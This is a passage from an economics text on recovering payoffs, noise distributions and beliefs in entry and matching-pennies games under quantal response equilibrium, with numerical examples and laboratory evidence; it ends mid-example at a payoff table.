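To measure payoffs without assuming a noise distribution, the economist needs something that changes them by known amounts. For example, the government might randomly assign each town a different license fee for a firm with no rivals. The firm enters a town if its base payoff plus noise exceeds the fee. If it enters 73% of towns with a fee of $130,000 and 50% of those with a fee of $230,000, its base payoff plus noise falls between these two amounts 23% of the time. A full range of fees would reveal the whole distribution of base payoff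 plus noise. If the noise averages zero, the mean of that distribution is the base payoff, and the spread around the mean comes from the noise. The results are in dollars, so the economist doesn't need to assume a value for λ.

Haile and colleagues warn that this is harder in a game because opponents react. When A's fee rises, B expects less competition and enters more often. This also affects A's expected payoff, so the economist doesn't know how much that payoff has changed.

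The opponent's reaction can also limit how much a player's expected payoff changes. In the matching pennies game above, suppose both players have logit responses with λ = 1. At X = 1, both play each action half the time, and Up and Down are equally good for Row. If Column kept playing Left half the time, raising X to 9 would make Up better by 4. But Column responds by playing Left only 26% of the time, so Up is better by only about 1.1. The experimenter would have to raise X to about 44 to reach a difference of 4.

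*Identification and Estimation of Games With Incomplete Information Using Excluded Regressors* (Lewbel and Tang, 2012) shows how to account for the opponent's reaction when each player has two actions. The method requires a variable for each player, such as a firm's license fee, that shifts the player's payoff without changing the player's strategic effect.

Suppose A enters 75% of the time and B 60%. The method for finding δ compares two small changes:

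1. Charge B an extra $10,000. B's entry rate falls by 2.93 percentage points, and A's rises by 1.10 points. A's own costs haven't changed, so A's entry rate moves by 1.10/2.93 ≈ 0.375 points in the opposite direction for each point that B's moves.
2. Charge A an extra $10,000 instead. A's entry rate falls by 2.29 points, and B's rises by 1.10 points. B's rise explains 0.375 × 1.10 ≈ 0.41 points of A's fall. The remaining 1.88 points are the direct effect of the fee.
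3. A one-point rise in B's entry rate therefore affects A a fifth as much as a $10,000 fee (0.375/1.88 ≈ 0.2), so it costs A $2,000. Expected payoffs are linear in B's entry rate, so going from no chance of B's entry to certainty costs A $200,000. This is δ.

We generated these figures from a logit QRE with a noise scale of $100,000 and a strategic effect of −$200,000 for both firms, but the calculation doesn't use either fact. The shape of the noise determines how much A's entry rate responds to a small change in its expected payoff. That response is the same whether the change comes from a fee or from B's behavior, so it cancels in step 3.

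Once δ is known, the economist can trace out the distribution of A's noise as in the case without rivals. For each market, the economist adds A's fee to the expected cost of competition, which is $200,000 times B's entry rate. A's entry rate at each total cost is the probability that its base payoff plus noise exceeds that cost. If A enters half the time when the total cost is $230,000, and the noise has a median of zero, then A's base payoff is $230,000.

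To recover the whole distribution, the economist needs some total costs low enough that A almost always enters and others high enough that it almost never does. Without subsidies, the total cost can't fall below zero, and at zero A would still stay out 9% of the time. The economist can't tell from the data whether A would lose $300,000 or $3 million on its worst draws. These extreme draws affect the mean of the distribution but not the median, so the base payoff is not identified if the economist assumes that the noise has a mean of zero rather than a median of zero.

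Lewbel and Tang suggest using a fixed cost of entry, since it doesn't affect how much a firm produces afterward. The observed part of the cost must also be independent of the firm's private noise, given the market's other observed characteristics. This condition would fail if towns charged higher fees to firms they expected to do well.

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, apply this idea in the laboratory. They hold one player's monetary payoffs fixed and vary the opponent's. The player's expected payoff difference is then a linear function of the opponent's choice probability, so any curvature in the relationship between the two players' choice probabilities comes from the noise.

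In the entry game, varying B's behavior in this way would not reveal the sizes of m and δ, because any m and any negative δ would fit the choice frequencies given a suitable noise distribution. Experimenters also know the monetary payoffs and can assume that a given amount of money is worth the same to a player in every game. Under invariance, Hoelzemann and colleagues can then recover both how players value money and the distribution of their noise.

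In their matching pennies experiment, Hoelzemann and colleagues strongly rejected logit noise. Very small and very large errors were more common than under a logit distribution, and moderate ones were rarer. Subjects also tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen, so the noise did not average zero. Under conventional assumptions, including logit noise, the researchers rejected quantal response behavior for 70% of participants, but with flexible noise and preferences they rejected it for 30%. In their simulations, when the assumed noise distribution or value of money was wrong, a test meant to reject a true quantal response equilibrium 5% of the time could reject it more than 90% of the time.

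### What each assumption about the noise allows

The table compares what an economist can learn about A from the two groups of markets under increasingly weak assumptions.

| Assumption about A's noise | From the first group alone | From both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with λ = 1 | m + 0.6δ = 1.10 | m = 2.3, δ = −2 |
| Normal with the same standard deviation | m + 0.6δ = 1.22 | m = 2.45, δ = −2.05 |
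| Exchangeable, and the same in both groups | m + 0.6δ is positive | m is positive, and δ is between −1.67m and 0 |
| Unrestricted, but the same in both groups | Nothing | δ is negative |
| Unrestricted, and possibly different in each group | Nothing | Nothing |

Under exchangeable noise, the lower limit on δ comes from the first group of markets. There, A enters more than half the time when B enters 60% of the time, so the expected harm from B, 0.6 times the size of δ, must be smaller than m. More groups could tighten this limit, but they could not set the scale of m and δ. A cost measured in dollars, like the license fees above, would set it.

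## Several equilibria and mistaken beliefs

The calculations so far have assumed that A was responding to B's observed entry rate. This assumption can be wrong even with unlimited data. If B enters often in some markets and rarely in others, its overall rate may not be its rate in any of them. A may also be wrong about how often B enters. Either way, the economist puts the wrong weight on δ. The noise is again logit with λ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

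### A game with three equilibria

Suppose two restaurants are deciding whether to open on the same street, and each would bring customers to the other. Both have a base payoff m of −3 and a strategic effect δ of 6, so a restaurant loses 3 if it opens alone and earns 3 if both open. If each expects the other to enter with probability q, its expected payoff from entering is −3 + 6q. The logit probability of entering then equals q at three values of q, about 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93.

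Several symmetric equilibria are possible only if the strategic effect δ is above 4, because a rise of one percentage point in expected entry raises the logit response by at most δ/4 points. At the middle equilibrium of 0.50, a one-point rise in expected entry raises actual entry by 1.5 points, so restaurants that learn from experience would tend to move away from it and toward one of the other two equilibria.

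Suppose three quarters of streets are at the high equilibrium and one quarter at the low one. The pooled entry rate is 0.71, and its log-odds are 0.92. The true payoffs imply an expected payoff of −3 + 6 × 0.71 ≈ 1.29 at that rate. The average of the log-odds across streets equals this expected payoff, but the log-odds of the average entry rate do not, because log-odds are not linear in probability. An economist who already knew that m = −3, perhaps from streets with room for only one restaurant, would calculate δ from the pooled rate as (0.92 + 3)/0.71 ≈ 5.5 instead of 6.

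The problem may be undetectable from the entry rate alone. If the streets were split evenly, the pooled rate would be 0.50, which is itself an equilibrium.

### Using the switch between equilibria

If the economist can tell which streets are at which equilibrium, having two equilibria is an advantage. The two groups of streets give two equations:

m + 0.93δ = 2.58

m + 0.07δ = −2.58

Subtracting gives 0.86δ = 5.16, so δ = 6 and m = −3. The switch between equilibria provides the same kind of variation as a payoff shifter. *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2009) uses multiple equilibria in this way to help identify radio stations' incentives.

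The economist can sort the streets by observing each one many times. If a street stays at the same equilibrium for 20 periods, a restaurant will enter about 19 times at the high equilibrium and once or twice at the low one, so the economist will almost never confuse the two.

Imperfect sorting can cause large errors. Suppose the economist sorts streets by region, and the high equilibrium holds on three quarters of northern streets but only one quarter of southern ones. The entry rates are then 0.71 in the north and 0.29 in the south, with log-odds of 0.92 and −0.92. If the economist assumes that all streets in a region are at the same equilibrium, the estimates are δ ≈ 4.3 and m ≈ −2.1.

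With three or more identical restaurants, the economist may not have to sort the streets. Suppose a third restaurant can open and payoffs depend on the share of rivals that enter, so the equilibrium entry rates stay the same. Each restaurant enters 71% of the time, any given pair both enter 65% of the time, and all three enter 60% of the time. Only one pair of entry rates and one split of the streets between them can produce these three numbers. With two restaurants, the economist has only the first two numbers, which are not enough to determine two entry rates and a split.

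### What correlated entry reveals

Within each equilibrium, the restaurants' decisions are independent because their noise is independent. Pooling the streets makes the decisions correlated, since one restaurant's entry suggests that the street is at the high equilibrium.

| | One equilibrium with an entry rate of 71% | Mixture of the high and low equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Both enter | 51% | 65% |
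| Exactly one enters | 41% | 13% |
| Neither enters | 8% | 22% |

De Paula and Tang (2012) turned this observation into a test in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*. They assume that private noise is independent across players given the observed conditions. The data then contain more than one equilibrium if and only if some player's decision is correlated with the number of rivals who act. This correlation has the same sign as δ.

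De Paula and Tang (2011) gave the proof in a working-paper version of the article. In outline:

1. In any single equilibrium, a player's decision is independent of its rivals' decisions, so the correlation is zero.
2. If δ is positive, a player enters more often in equilibria where it expects more rivals to enter. Across equilibria, its entry rate and the expected number of rivals therefore rise and fall together, which makes the correlation positive.
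3. If δ is negative, a player enters less often in equilibria where it expects more rivals, so the correlation is negative.

For example, suppose two competing firms each have m = 3 and δ = −6. In one equilibrium, A enters 93% of the time and B 7%, and in another the rates are reversed. If half the markets are in each equilibrium, both firms enter 50% of the time overall, but they enter together in only 7% of markets instead of 25%.

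The economist does not need to know the noise distribution or how the players settle on an equilibrium. De Paula and Tang assume that each rival has the same effect on a player, although they can replace the number of rivals who act with certain other known measures, such as whether any rival acts. In games with three or more players, some may behave the same way in every equilibrium. Their procedure finds which players change their behavior across equilibria, and an economist can still estimate the payoffs of the others with methods that assume a single equilibrium.

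The result gives the sign of δ but not its size. If no correlation appears, it gives neither, because the data may come from a single equilibrium.

### Differences between markets that only the players see

Unobserved differences between streets can also cause correlation. Suppose the two restaurants have no effect on each other, but three quarters of the streets have heavy foot traffic, which the economist's data omit. Each restaurant's payoff from entering is 2.58 on a busy street and −2.58 on a quiet one. The entry rates are again 0.93 and 0.07, and every frequency in the table above stays the same. An economist who attributed the correlation to multiple equilibria would conclude that δ = 6 when it is zero.

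The same frequencies could also arise if the restaurants were competitors, with δ = −2 and base payoffs of 4.43 on busy streets and −2.43 on quiet ones. Observing each street for 20 periods does not help tell these cases apart if foot traffic is as persistent as an equilibrium.

Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, give conditions for separating the two explanations. They call a combination of hidden market conditions and an equilibrium a type. Their method has three steps:

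1. Use the independence of private noise to break down the joint frequencies of the players' actions into a few types, each with its own choice probabilities.
2. Within each type, use payoff shifters to recover the players' payoffs.
3. Compare the payoffs. Types with the same payoffs are different equilibria of the same game, and types with different payoffs are different kinds of market.

In the restaurant example, suppose an event raises A's costs but not B's. If the types are two equilibria, B will enter less often because it expects A to enter less often. If the types are instead busy and quiet streets and δ is zero, B's entry rate will not change on either kind of street.

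The first step requires at least three players. With n players, the number of types cannot exceed the number of actions raised to the power (n − 1)/2, with the exponent rounded down. Three firms choosing whether to enter allow two types, which could be two equilibria or two kinds of market. Two kinds of market with two equilibria in each make four types, which require five firms. The types must also behave differently enough from one another, and the economist must know the distribution of the private noise up to its scale.

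The first step finds the types separately for each value of the payoff shifters, without showing how the types at one value match those at another. This creates a problem for the second step that Aguirregabiria and Mira say earlier work had neglected. In one of their examples, a player has two rivals, and its payoff from acting is 6 if neither rival acts, 2 if one does and −1 if both do. If the economist swaps the two types at half of the shifter values, the estimated payoffs are −15.1 if neither rival acts, 11.1 or 8.1 if one does, depending on which rival it is, and −4.1 if both do.

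One solution is to assume that the types always rank in the same order from most to least common. Another is to assume that the hidden condition adds to a player's payoff without changing the effect of its rivals, and that the average amount it adds is the same at every value of the observed variables. Heavy foot traffic would violate the first part of that assumption if competition mattered less on busy streets.

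With two firms and two types, the joint frequencies provide only three equations for five unknowns: two entry rates for each firm and the split between types. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that payoff shifters can sometimes supply the missing equations if they provide more than are needed to recover the payoffs. They prove this only locally, meaning that no other payoffs near the true ones fit the data, though distant ones might.

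Their method also fails if some firms share information that others lack, for example if two of three restaurants have seen a confidential market report. Aguirregabiria and Mira cite work by Magnolfi and Roncoroni that allows for many such arrangements by using a weaker equilibrium concept, Bayes correlated equilibrium. Weaker assumptions about what players know make it harder to identify payoffs uniquely.

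### Testing for a single equilibrium

An economist who hopes to use multiple equilibria because no payoff shifter is available cannot use payoff shifters to check that there are multiple equilibria. Marcoux (2024), in *Sharp Test for Equilibrium Uniqueness in Discrete Games with Private Information*, offers a test that avoids estimating payoffs. It requires a proxy, an observed variable that is related to the hidden market condition. The proxy must satisfy three main conditions:

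- The mix of hidden conditions varies with the proxy, but every condition that can occur at one value of the proxy can also occur at the others.
- For a given hidden condition, the proxy has no further relationship with the players' choices or with which equilibrium they play.
- The proxy takes at least as many values as there are hidden conditions.

The number of hidden conditions also cannot exceed the number of possible combinations of actions. When two firms each decide whether to enter a market, there are four combinations, so the test can allow for up to four hidden conditions. Aguirregabiria and Mira's first step cannot separate even two hidden conditions when there are two firms.

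If each hidden condition has only one equilibrium, the firms' decisions must be independent of each other among markets with the same condition. The economist can't tell which markets share a condition, but differences in the firms' behavior across values of the proxy limit how the firms could behave under each one. The test rejects a single equilibrium if independent decisions within each condition could not have produced the data.

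Marcoux suggests the number of businesses in a town as a proxy for zoning restrictions in a study of pharmacy chains. The proxy would fail if office workers shop at nearby pharmacies, because the number of businesses would then affect entry directly. Realized profits would be a worse choice, since they depend on which equilibrium the firms played.

A rejection could also mean that the economist has allowed for too few hidden conditions, or for none. Marcoux's method can test the assumptions about hidden conditions separately. Tests that look only for correlation, including de Paula and Tang's 2012 test, may reject a single equilibrium when the correlation comes only from something the firms know and the economist does not. Marcoux notes that a 2020 working paper by de Paula and Tang relaxes the restriction that firms have no such information, but it requires the economist to group markets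 that are likely to be in the same equilibrium.

### When a player is wrong about its rival

Multiple equilibria also make it harder for players to predict each other. A restaurant that did not know which equilibrium its street was in might expect its rival to enter at the average rate of 71%. It would then enter 78% of the time, which is not its entry rate in any of the three equilibria.

A's log-odds depend on the rate at which it believes B enters, not on B's actual rate. In the two groups of markets from earlier sections, A's log-odds are 1.10 and 1.90. If A correctly believes that B enters 60% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second, these log-odds give m = 2.3 and δ = −2.

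Now suppose A underestimates the difference between the groups and believes that B enters 50% of the time in the first and 30% in the second. A's payoffs must then satisfy

m + 0.5δ = 1.10

m + 0.3δ = 1.90,

which gives δ = −4 and m = 3.1. The economist who assumes correct beliefs recovers only half of the true δ, because A's beliefs differ by only half as much as B's actual rates. If A did not notice any difference between the groups, its log-odds would be the same in both, and the economist would conclude that competition has no effect.

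If the government required B to enter every market and A knew it, A would enter 29% of the time, but the economist would predict 57%. But the economist would correctly predict A's response to a change in B's behavior if A misjudged it in the same way as before. In both groups, A's belief equals 0.2 plus half of B's actual rate q. As long as that continues, A's log-odds are 3.1 − 4(0.2 + 0.5q) = 2.3 − 2q, which matches the economist's estimate.

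Pooling data from different equilibria can also make correct beliefs look mistaken. In the restaurant example, an economist who knew that m = −3 and δ = 6 but overlooked the two equilibria would infer from the pooled log-odds of 0.92 a belief of (0.92 + 3)/6 ≈ 65%. The actual pooled rate is 71%, so the restaurants would seem to underestimate each other, although each has correct beliefs about its own street.

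### Replacing equilibrium with rounds of reasoning

In *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (2008), Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer assume that players reason about each other but may hold incorrect beliefs. A level-1 player chooses the best action given some belief, however unrealistic. A level-2 player assumes that its rival is at least level 1, so it rules out entry rates that the rival could not justify under any belief. A level-3 player assumes that its rival is at least level 2, and so on. From level 2 onward, players must know each other's payoffs and the distribution of the noise, but not its actual values.

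Suppose A has a base payoff of m = 2.3, B has a base payoff of 1.91, and both have a strategic effect of δ = −2. In equilibrium, A enters 75% of the time and B 60%. The table shows what each level of reasoning allows.

| A's level | A's possible beliefs about B's entry rate | A's possible entry rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–100% | 57–91% |
| 2 | 48–87% | 64–79% |
| 3 | 52–68% | 72–78% |
| 4 | 58–65% | 73–76% |

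Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer show that if a game has only one equilibrium, the ranges shrink to it as the level increases. If there are several, the ranges include all of them at every level. In the restaurant game, no amount of reasoning would rule out any belief between 7% and 93%.

An economist who doesn't know the payoffs can work backward from these ranges. If A is level 1 and competition never helps it, A's log-odds must lie between m + δ and m. The two groups of markets then imply that m is at least 1.90 and m + δ is at most 1.10, so δ is at most −0.8. The data don't limit how harmful competition could be, since A may have barely noticed the difference in B's behavior. Assuming a higher level would narrow the set of possible payoffs, but the economist would have to justify assuming that firms reason that far.

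### Assuming that beliefs are right in a few situations

Another approach allows any beliefs in most markets but assumes that they are correct in some. Xie reports that Aguirregabiria and Magesan took this approach in 2020, with a known noise distribution. When two firms, A and B, are deciding whether to enter a market, A's beliefs have to be correct at only two values of B's payoff shifter. Those two values identify m and δ, and we can then recover A's beliefs at all other values from its log-odds.

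For example, suppose that in a third group of markets A enters 70% of the time and B 40%. If A's beliefs are right in the first two groups, m = 2.3 and δ = −2. A's log-odds of 0.85 in the third group then imply that A believes B enters (2.3 − 0.85)/2 ≈ 73% of the time there.

The estimate of δ depends heavily on where the economist assumes A's beliefs are right. If they are right in the second and third groups instead, δ is about −5.3, and A believes that B enters only 35% of the time in the first group. If A's payoffs are the same in all three groups, its beliefs can't be right in all of them, but the data do not show which group is the exception.

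Xie argues that players are most likely to have correct beliefs in familiar situations, such as market conditions that a firm has seen before. He cites experiments by Goeree and Holt in which equilibrium predicted behavior well at one set of payoffs and badly after the payoffs changed. Outside the laboratory, the economist has to judge which conditions a firm finds familiar.

### Testing beliefs without knowing the noise distribution

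The economist cannot convert entry rates into expected payoffs if the noise distribution is unknown. Xie solves this by comparing two situations in which A enters equally often. If A's noise has the same distribution in both, A's expected payoff must be the same too.

Suppose A pays a license fee in some markets but not in others, while B's costs vary widely within both kinds of market. The economist looks for markets in which A enters 70%, 75% or 80% of the time and records how often B enters in each.

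| A's entry rate | B's entry rate where A pays no fee | B's entry rate where A pays a fee |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.6% | 57.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 80% | 45.6% | 30.6% |

The test has three steps:

1. A's expected payoff rises by some unknown amount as its entry rate goes from 70% to 75%, and by another unknown amount from 75% to 80%. Both amounts are the same with the fee as without it.
2. For a given fee, A's expected payoff is a linear function of its belief about B. The ratio between the two changes in A's belief must therefore be the same with and without the fee.
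3. If A's beliefs are correct, B's actual entry rates must show the same pattern. In the table, B's rate falls by 12.6 points and then by 14.4, a ratio of 1.14, in both columns.

If B's rates in the last column were 65%, 45% and 31%, the ratio would be 0.7, and A would have to be wrong about B in at least some of the markets. The test compares ratios rather than the changes themselves because A's payoff shifter may affect δ as well as m. With more than two players, the test becomes a condition on a matrix of the rivals' choice probabilities.

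A simpler test is possible if two variables shift B's payoffs, such as the distance to its warehouse and its financing costs. Suppose B is far from its warehouse but has cheap financing in some markets, and is close to it but has expensive financing in others. If A pays the same fee and enters 75% of the time in both kinds of market, it must hold the same belief about how often B enters. If B enters 60% of the time in one kind and 50% in the other, A's belief is wrong in at least one.

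Xie also recovers the payoffs without knowing the noise distribution. He assumes that A's beliefs are right at one level of the fee, whatever B's costs are. If A enters less when B enters more, δ is negative, and the economist can set it to −1 to fix the unit of payoffs. The economist then finds markets in which A enters half the time. If the noise has a median of zero, A's expected payoff is zero there, so m equals B's entry rate. Once the economist knows m and δ at that fee, he can calculate A's expected payoff at each of its other entry rates and so recover the noise distribution.

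In our example, A would enter 57% of the time without a fee even if B always entered, so the economist has to use markets with a fee. At a fee of 1, A enters half the time when B enters 65% of the time, so m is 0.65 in units of the strategic effect.

To recover payoffs and beliefs at other fees, the economist also has to assume that A's beliefs are correct at two values of B's shifter. With n players who each have two actions, this number rises to 2^(n−1). With more than two players, the method still identifies payoffs but only narrows beliefs to a set, because A might overestimate one rival and underestimate another, and different combinations of such errors can leave its expected payoff unchanged.

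With more than two actions, Xie needs further assumptions. The rivals' payoff shifters must be able to move all of a player's choice probabilities separately, and the noise must preserve the ranking of actions by expected payoff, as in the monotonicity axiom.

The data can pass these tests even when beliefs are wrong. If A always believes that B's entry rate is 0.2 plus half of the actual rate, every change in A's belief is half as large as the change in B's behavior, and the ratios stay the same. A's choices are then identical to those of a firm with correct beliefs and a δ half as large. We could not distinguish the two from choice data alone, but an experimenter could ask the players what they expect.

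## Laboratory games in which the true payoffs are known

An experimenter can ask players what they expect and knows what each outcome pays them. A researcher can therefore treat part of the payoff table as unknown, estimate it from the players' choices as an economist would with field data, and compare the estimate with the true payoffs.

### Hiding one payoff at a time

Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, estimated known payoffs from choice frequencies in 12 two-player games with two actions per player, using data that Selten and Chmura published in 2008. In each of 108 sessions, four people in the Row role and four in the Column role played one game for 200 rounds. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22. Noti hid one of a game's eight payoffs, estimated it from the session's average choice frequencies and the other seven payoffs, and repeated this for each of the eight.

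If the economist knows λ and three of a player's four payoffs, the logit equation has only one unknown. Suppose Up pays x against Left and 10 against Right, while Down always pays 12. Column plays Left 20% of the time and Row plays Up 40% of the time. With λ = 1.05, the value Noti used, Up's expected payoff must be lower than Down's by ln(0.6/0.4)/1.05 ≈ 0.39. This gives 0.2x + 8 = 11.61, so x ≈ 18.1. An economist who assumed Nash play would treat Row as indifferent and get x = 20.

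Noti compared logit QRE and Nash equilibrium with four other models:

- **Quantal regret:** players tend toward actions that leave them with less regret over the whole sequence of rounds.
- **Action sampling:** players choose the best action against a small sample of the opponent's past choices.
- **Payoff sampling:** players try each action a few times and choose the one that paid most.
- **Impulse balance:** players are drawn toward the action that would have paid more in the last round, with losses counting double, until the pulls in each direction balance.

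| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| Logit QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

Logit QRE was clearly better than Nash equilibrium at estimating the hidden payoff. Its average error was about a tenth of the range of payoffs. Quantal regret had the lowest root mean squared error, a measure that gives large errors extra weight, but its advantage over logit QRE was not statistically significant. Estimates from the four behavioral equilibrium models, including logit QRE, were often very close to the hidden payoff but occasionally far off.

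Large errors are likely when the hidden payoff belongs to an outcome that rarely occurs. In the example, Column plays Left 20% of the time, so an error of 0.5 in Row's expected payoff difference becomes an error of 2.5 in x. If Column played Left 80% of the time, the error in x would be about 0.6.

The test was also easier than a field study would be. The λ of 1.05 is the value that best fits these same 12 games given their true payoffs, which an economist trying to estimate payoffs would not have. The sample sizes in the two sampling models were fitted the same way. Noti set quantal regret's parameter by a rule of thumb, and estimating it for each game from the other 11 did not change the ranking. Noti also kept every estimate between 0 and 22, and allowing a wider range made all the methods less accurate.

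### Recovering what bidders were willing to pay

Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tried to recover many hidden values at once. They used an experiment in which 18 MBA students in Houston bid in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder won and paid their own bid. Before each auction, every student privately learned what the object was worth to them, an amount drawn uniformly between $0 and $30. Each student then submitted one bid for an auction with three bidders and another for an auction with six, to be used depending on the actual number.

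Under Nash equilibrium with identical, risk-neutral bidders, the economist can calculate each value v from the bid b:

v = b + G(b)/[(N − 1)g(b)],

where N is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of bids below b and g(b) is the density of bids at b. With three bidders, the equilibrium is to bid two thirds of one's value. A bid of $16 then implies a value of $24.

The students bid more than this, about 81% of their values with three bidders. Someone with a value of $24 would bid about $19.50, which the formula would turn into a value of about $29. The estimates for three bidders therefore included many values between $30 and $40, which nobody had.

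Bajari and Hortacsu compared five versions of their models. The table shows the mean absolute error in the estimated distribution of values. An error of 0.10 means that the estimated share of values below a given amount was off by about ten percentage points on average.

| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, risk-averse bidders | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Nash, risk-neutral bidders who may differ | 0.031 | 0.053 |
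| Nash, identical risk-neutral bidders | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Bidders who learn from past bids | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Logit QRE | 0.118 | 0.105 |

Logit QRE ranked fourth with three bidders and last with six. Its estimated values ranged from $2.31 to $38.12 with three bidders and from $8.44 to $31.21 with six, although the same students had submitted both sets of bids with the same values in mind.

The model fails because low bids hardly ever win. If five rivals bid as in the Nash equilibrium, a bid of $10 wins about 1% of the time. Every bid below $10 has an expected payoff close to zero, so the logit response predicts that someone with a value of $1 will choose among them almost at random, and a low bid would reveal little about the bidder's value. But no student bid more than the object was worth to them, and those with little chance of winning bid close to their values.

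The two best results in the table also need qualifying. Bajari and Hortacsu could not get sensible estimates of risk aversion from the bids alone, so they used a figure from earlier experiments. Their preferred model allows bidders to differ, but its success with three bidders is hard to explain. Most students bid similar shares of their values, so allowing for differences should leave most estimates about 22% too high. The reported estimates are instead about right on average, which is roughly what the formula would give with five rivals rather than two. Each session had six students, so the result may depend on how the calculation counted rivals.

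### Entry and exit in a laboratory market

Salz and Vespa (2019), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, also tested predictions. They had subjects play a market game under one set of payoffs, estimated those payoffs from the subjects' choices, and used the estimates to predict behavior under a different set. They then ran the second game to compare the predictions with actual behavior.

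Two subjects played firms that could enter or leave a market in each period. A firm alone in the market earned 2A, and competition from the other firm reduced this by 0.6, so 2A corresponds to m in the entry game and −0.6 corresponds to δ. Salz and Vespa set A at 0.05, 0.25 or 0.40 in different treatments. Entering cost 0.15 plus a random amount between 0 and 1, and a firm that left received a random amount in the same range. Each subject saw only their own random amounts, so the payoff noise was real private information with a known distribution. Salz and Vespa used a uniform distribution because it was easier to explain to subjects than the Gumbel distribution.

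When both firms were in the market, they could also collude by keeping output low. The estimates used only entry and exit decisions and assumed that firms never colluded. With A = 0.05, a competing firm would stay in the market 46% of the time if it was alone and 36% if its rival was there too. If the firms colluded, these rates would be 52% and 51%. An economist who assumed competition would then conclude that the rival did almost no harm.

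Many subjects tried to collude when the gains were high, but cooperation usually broke down quickly, and the resulting prediction errors were modest in most cases. Salz and Vespa isolated these errors by running each treatment again without the output choice. Subjects also entered and left less often than the equilibrium predicted. In the published version, they report that this inertia can cause large prediction errors. An economist who overlooked it could mistake reluctance to enter for a high entry cost.

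Salz and Vespa cite similar attempts to recover known parameters from experiments on job search, bargaining and voter turnout.

### Whether λ carries over from one game to another

Economists who compare two groups of markets usually assume λ is the same in both. Experimenters can check this assumption because they know the payoffs. Haile and colleagues note that studies of logit QRE typically estimate a new λ for each treatment. One exception is Capra and colleagues' 1999 study of the traveler's dilemma, in which a single noise distribution accounted for behavior across treatments.

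Other studies found that λ was not stable, including the auction experiments mentioned earlier (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002). Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) reported that a fixed distribution predicted behavior poorly across the games they analyzed. They suggested that the noise varies with the scale of the payoffs, as did Cason and Reynolds (2005).

More recently, Goeree and García-Pola ran 13 games with 141 subjects. They estimated λ separately for each game and still rejected logit QRE in nine of them. In the other four, λ ranged from 0.025 to 0.159 per token. Tokens were worth more in some games than in others, so the range is wider in money terms, from about 2 to 24 per Australian dollar. Each estimate comes from 56 to 135 choices, so some of the spread is sampling error.

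Much smaller changes in λ can make an estimate of δ badly wrong. In the example from earlier sections, B enters 60% of the time in the first group of markets and 20% in the second. A's true payoff parameters are m = 2.3 and δ = −2, so A's expected payoff from entering is 1.10 in the first group and 1.90 in the second. Suppose λ is 1 in the first group but not in the second, and the economist assumes it is 1 in both.

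| True λ in the second group | A's entry rate there | Estimated δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | −6.75 |
| 1 | 87% | −2 |
| 0.58 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.4 |

If λ falls by 42%, the economist concludes that competition has no effect on A, and if λ falls by half, competition seems to help A. Data from more markets would not reveal the mistake, because for any two entry rates there are values of m and δ that fit them.

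The economist could detect the change in λ by charging A the same small fee in some markets of each group while B's entry rate stayed the same. A fee of 0.5 would lower A's log-odds by 0.5 where λ is 1 but by only 0.25 where λ is 0.5.

### Risk aversion and the value of money

Experimenters know how much money each outcome pays, but not how much players value it. To a risk-averse player, an extra dollar matters less when the payoff is already high. Haile and colleagues describe asymmetric matching-pennies experiments, published by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey in 2003, in which QRE with independent and identically distributed noise fitted the data only with an added parameter for risk aversion.

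Adding this parameter means estimating two unknowns, risk aversion and λ, from the same choices. Suppose a player values an amount of money x at x^(1−r), where r = 0 means risk neutrality and higher values mean more risk aversion. Row has the following payoffs:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 55 | 10 |
| Row plays Down | 10 | 30 |

If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's log-odds of playing Up are

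λ{q[u(55) − u(10)] − (1 − q)[u(30) − u(10)]},

where u is the value Row places on each amount. A single frequency cannot determine both r and λ. But if q varies, the economist can look for the point at which Row plays Up half the time. A risk-neutral Row reaches it when Column plays Left 31% of the time, and a Row with r = 0.5 reaches it at 35%, whatever λ is. Once r is known, λ follows from how quickly Row's log-odds rise with q.

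This method requires at least three different amounts of money. If the 55 in the table were 30, Row would be indifferent at q = 0.5 for every r. The data would then determine only λ[u(30) − u(10)], and no variation in Column's behavior would separate risk aversion from precision.

Ignoring risk aversion also distorts recovered payoffs. Suppose r = 0.5 and an economist has to estimate the payoff whose true value is 55. If the economist assumes that Row is risk-neutral, Row's indifference at q = 0.35 implies a payoff of about 47.

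A parameter that improves the fit may not measure a stable attitude toward risk. Using the students' true values, Bajari and Hortacsu estimated each student's risk aversion separately from auctions with three bidders and auctions with six. The average estimate was about 0.53 with three bidders and 0.22 with six. One student's estimate fell from 0.49 to 0.06, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. The same person was bidding on the same object, so their attitude toward risk should not have changed.

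Bajari and Hortacsu also tried to estimate risk aversion, λ and the distribution of values together, and the fit was extremely poor. They point out that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had a much easier task in their 2002 auction paper, because that paper treated bidders' values as known.

### When a good fit is nearly uninformative

Even when logit QRE fits, the result may not mean much. In one game in McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper, each player has three actions. The table shows Row's payoffs, and Column's are the negatives of these.

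| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| A2 | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| A3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

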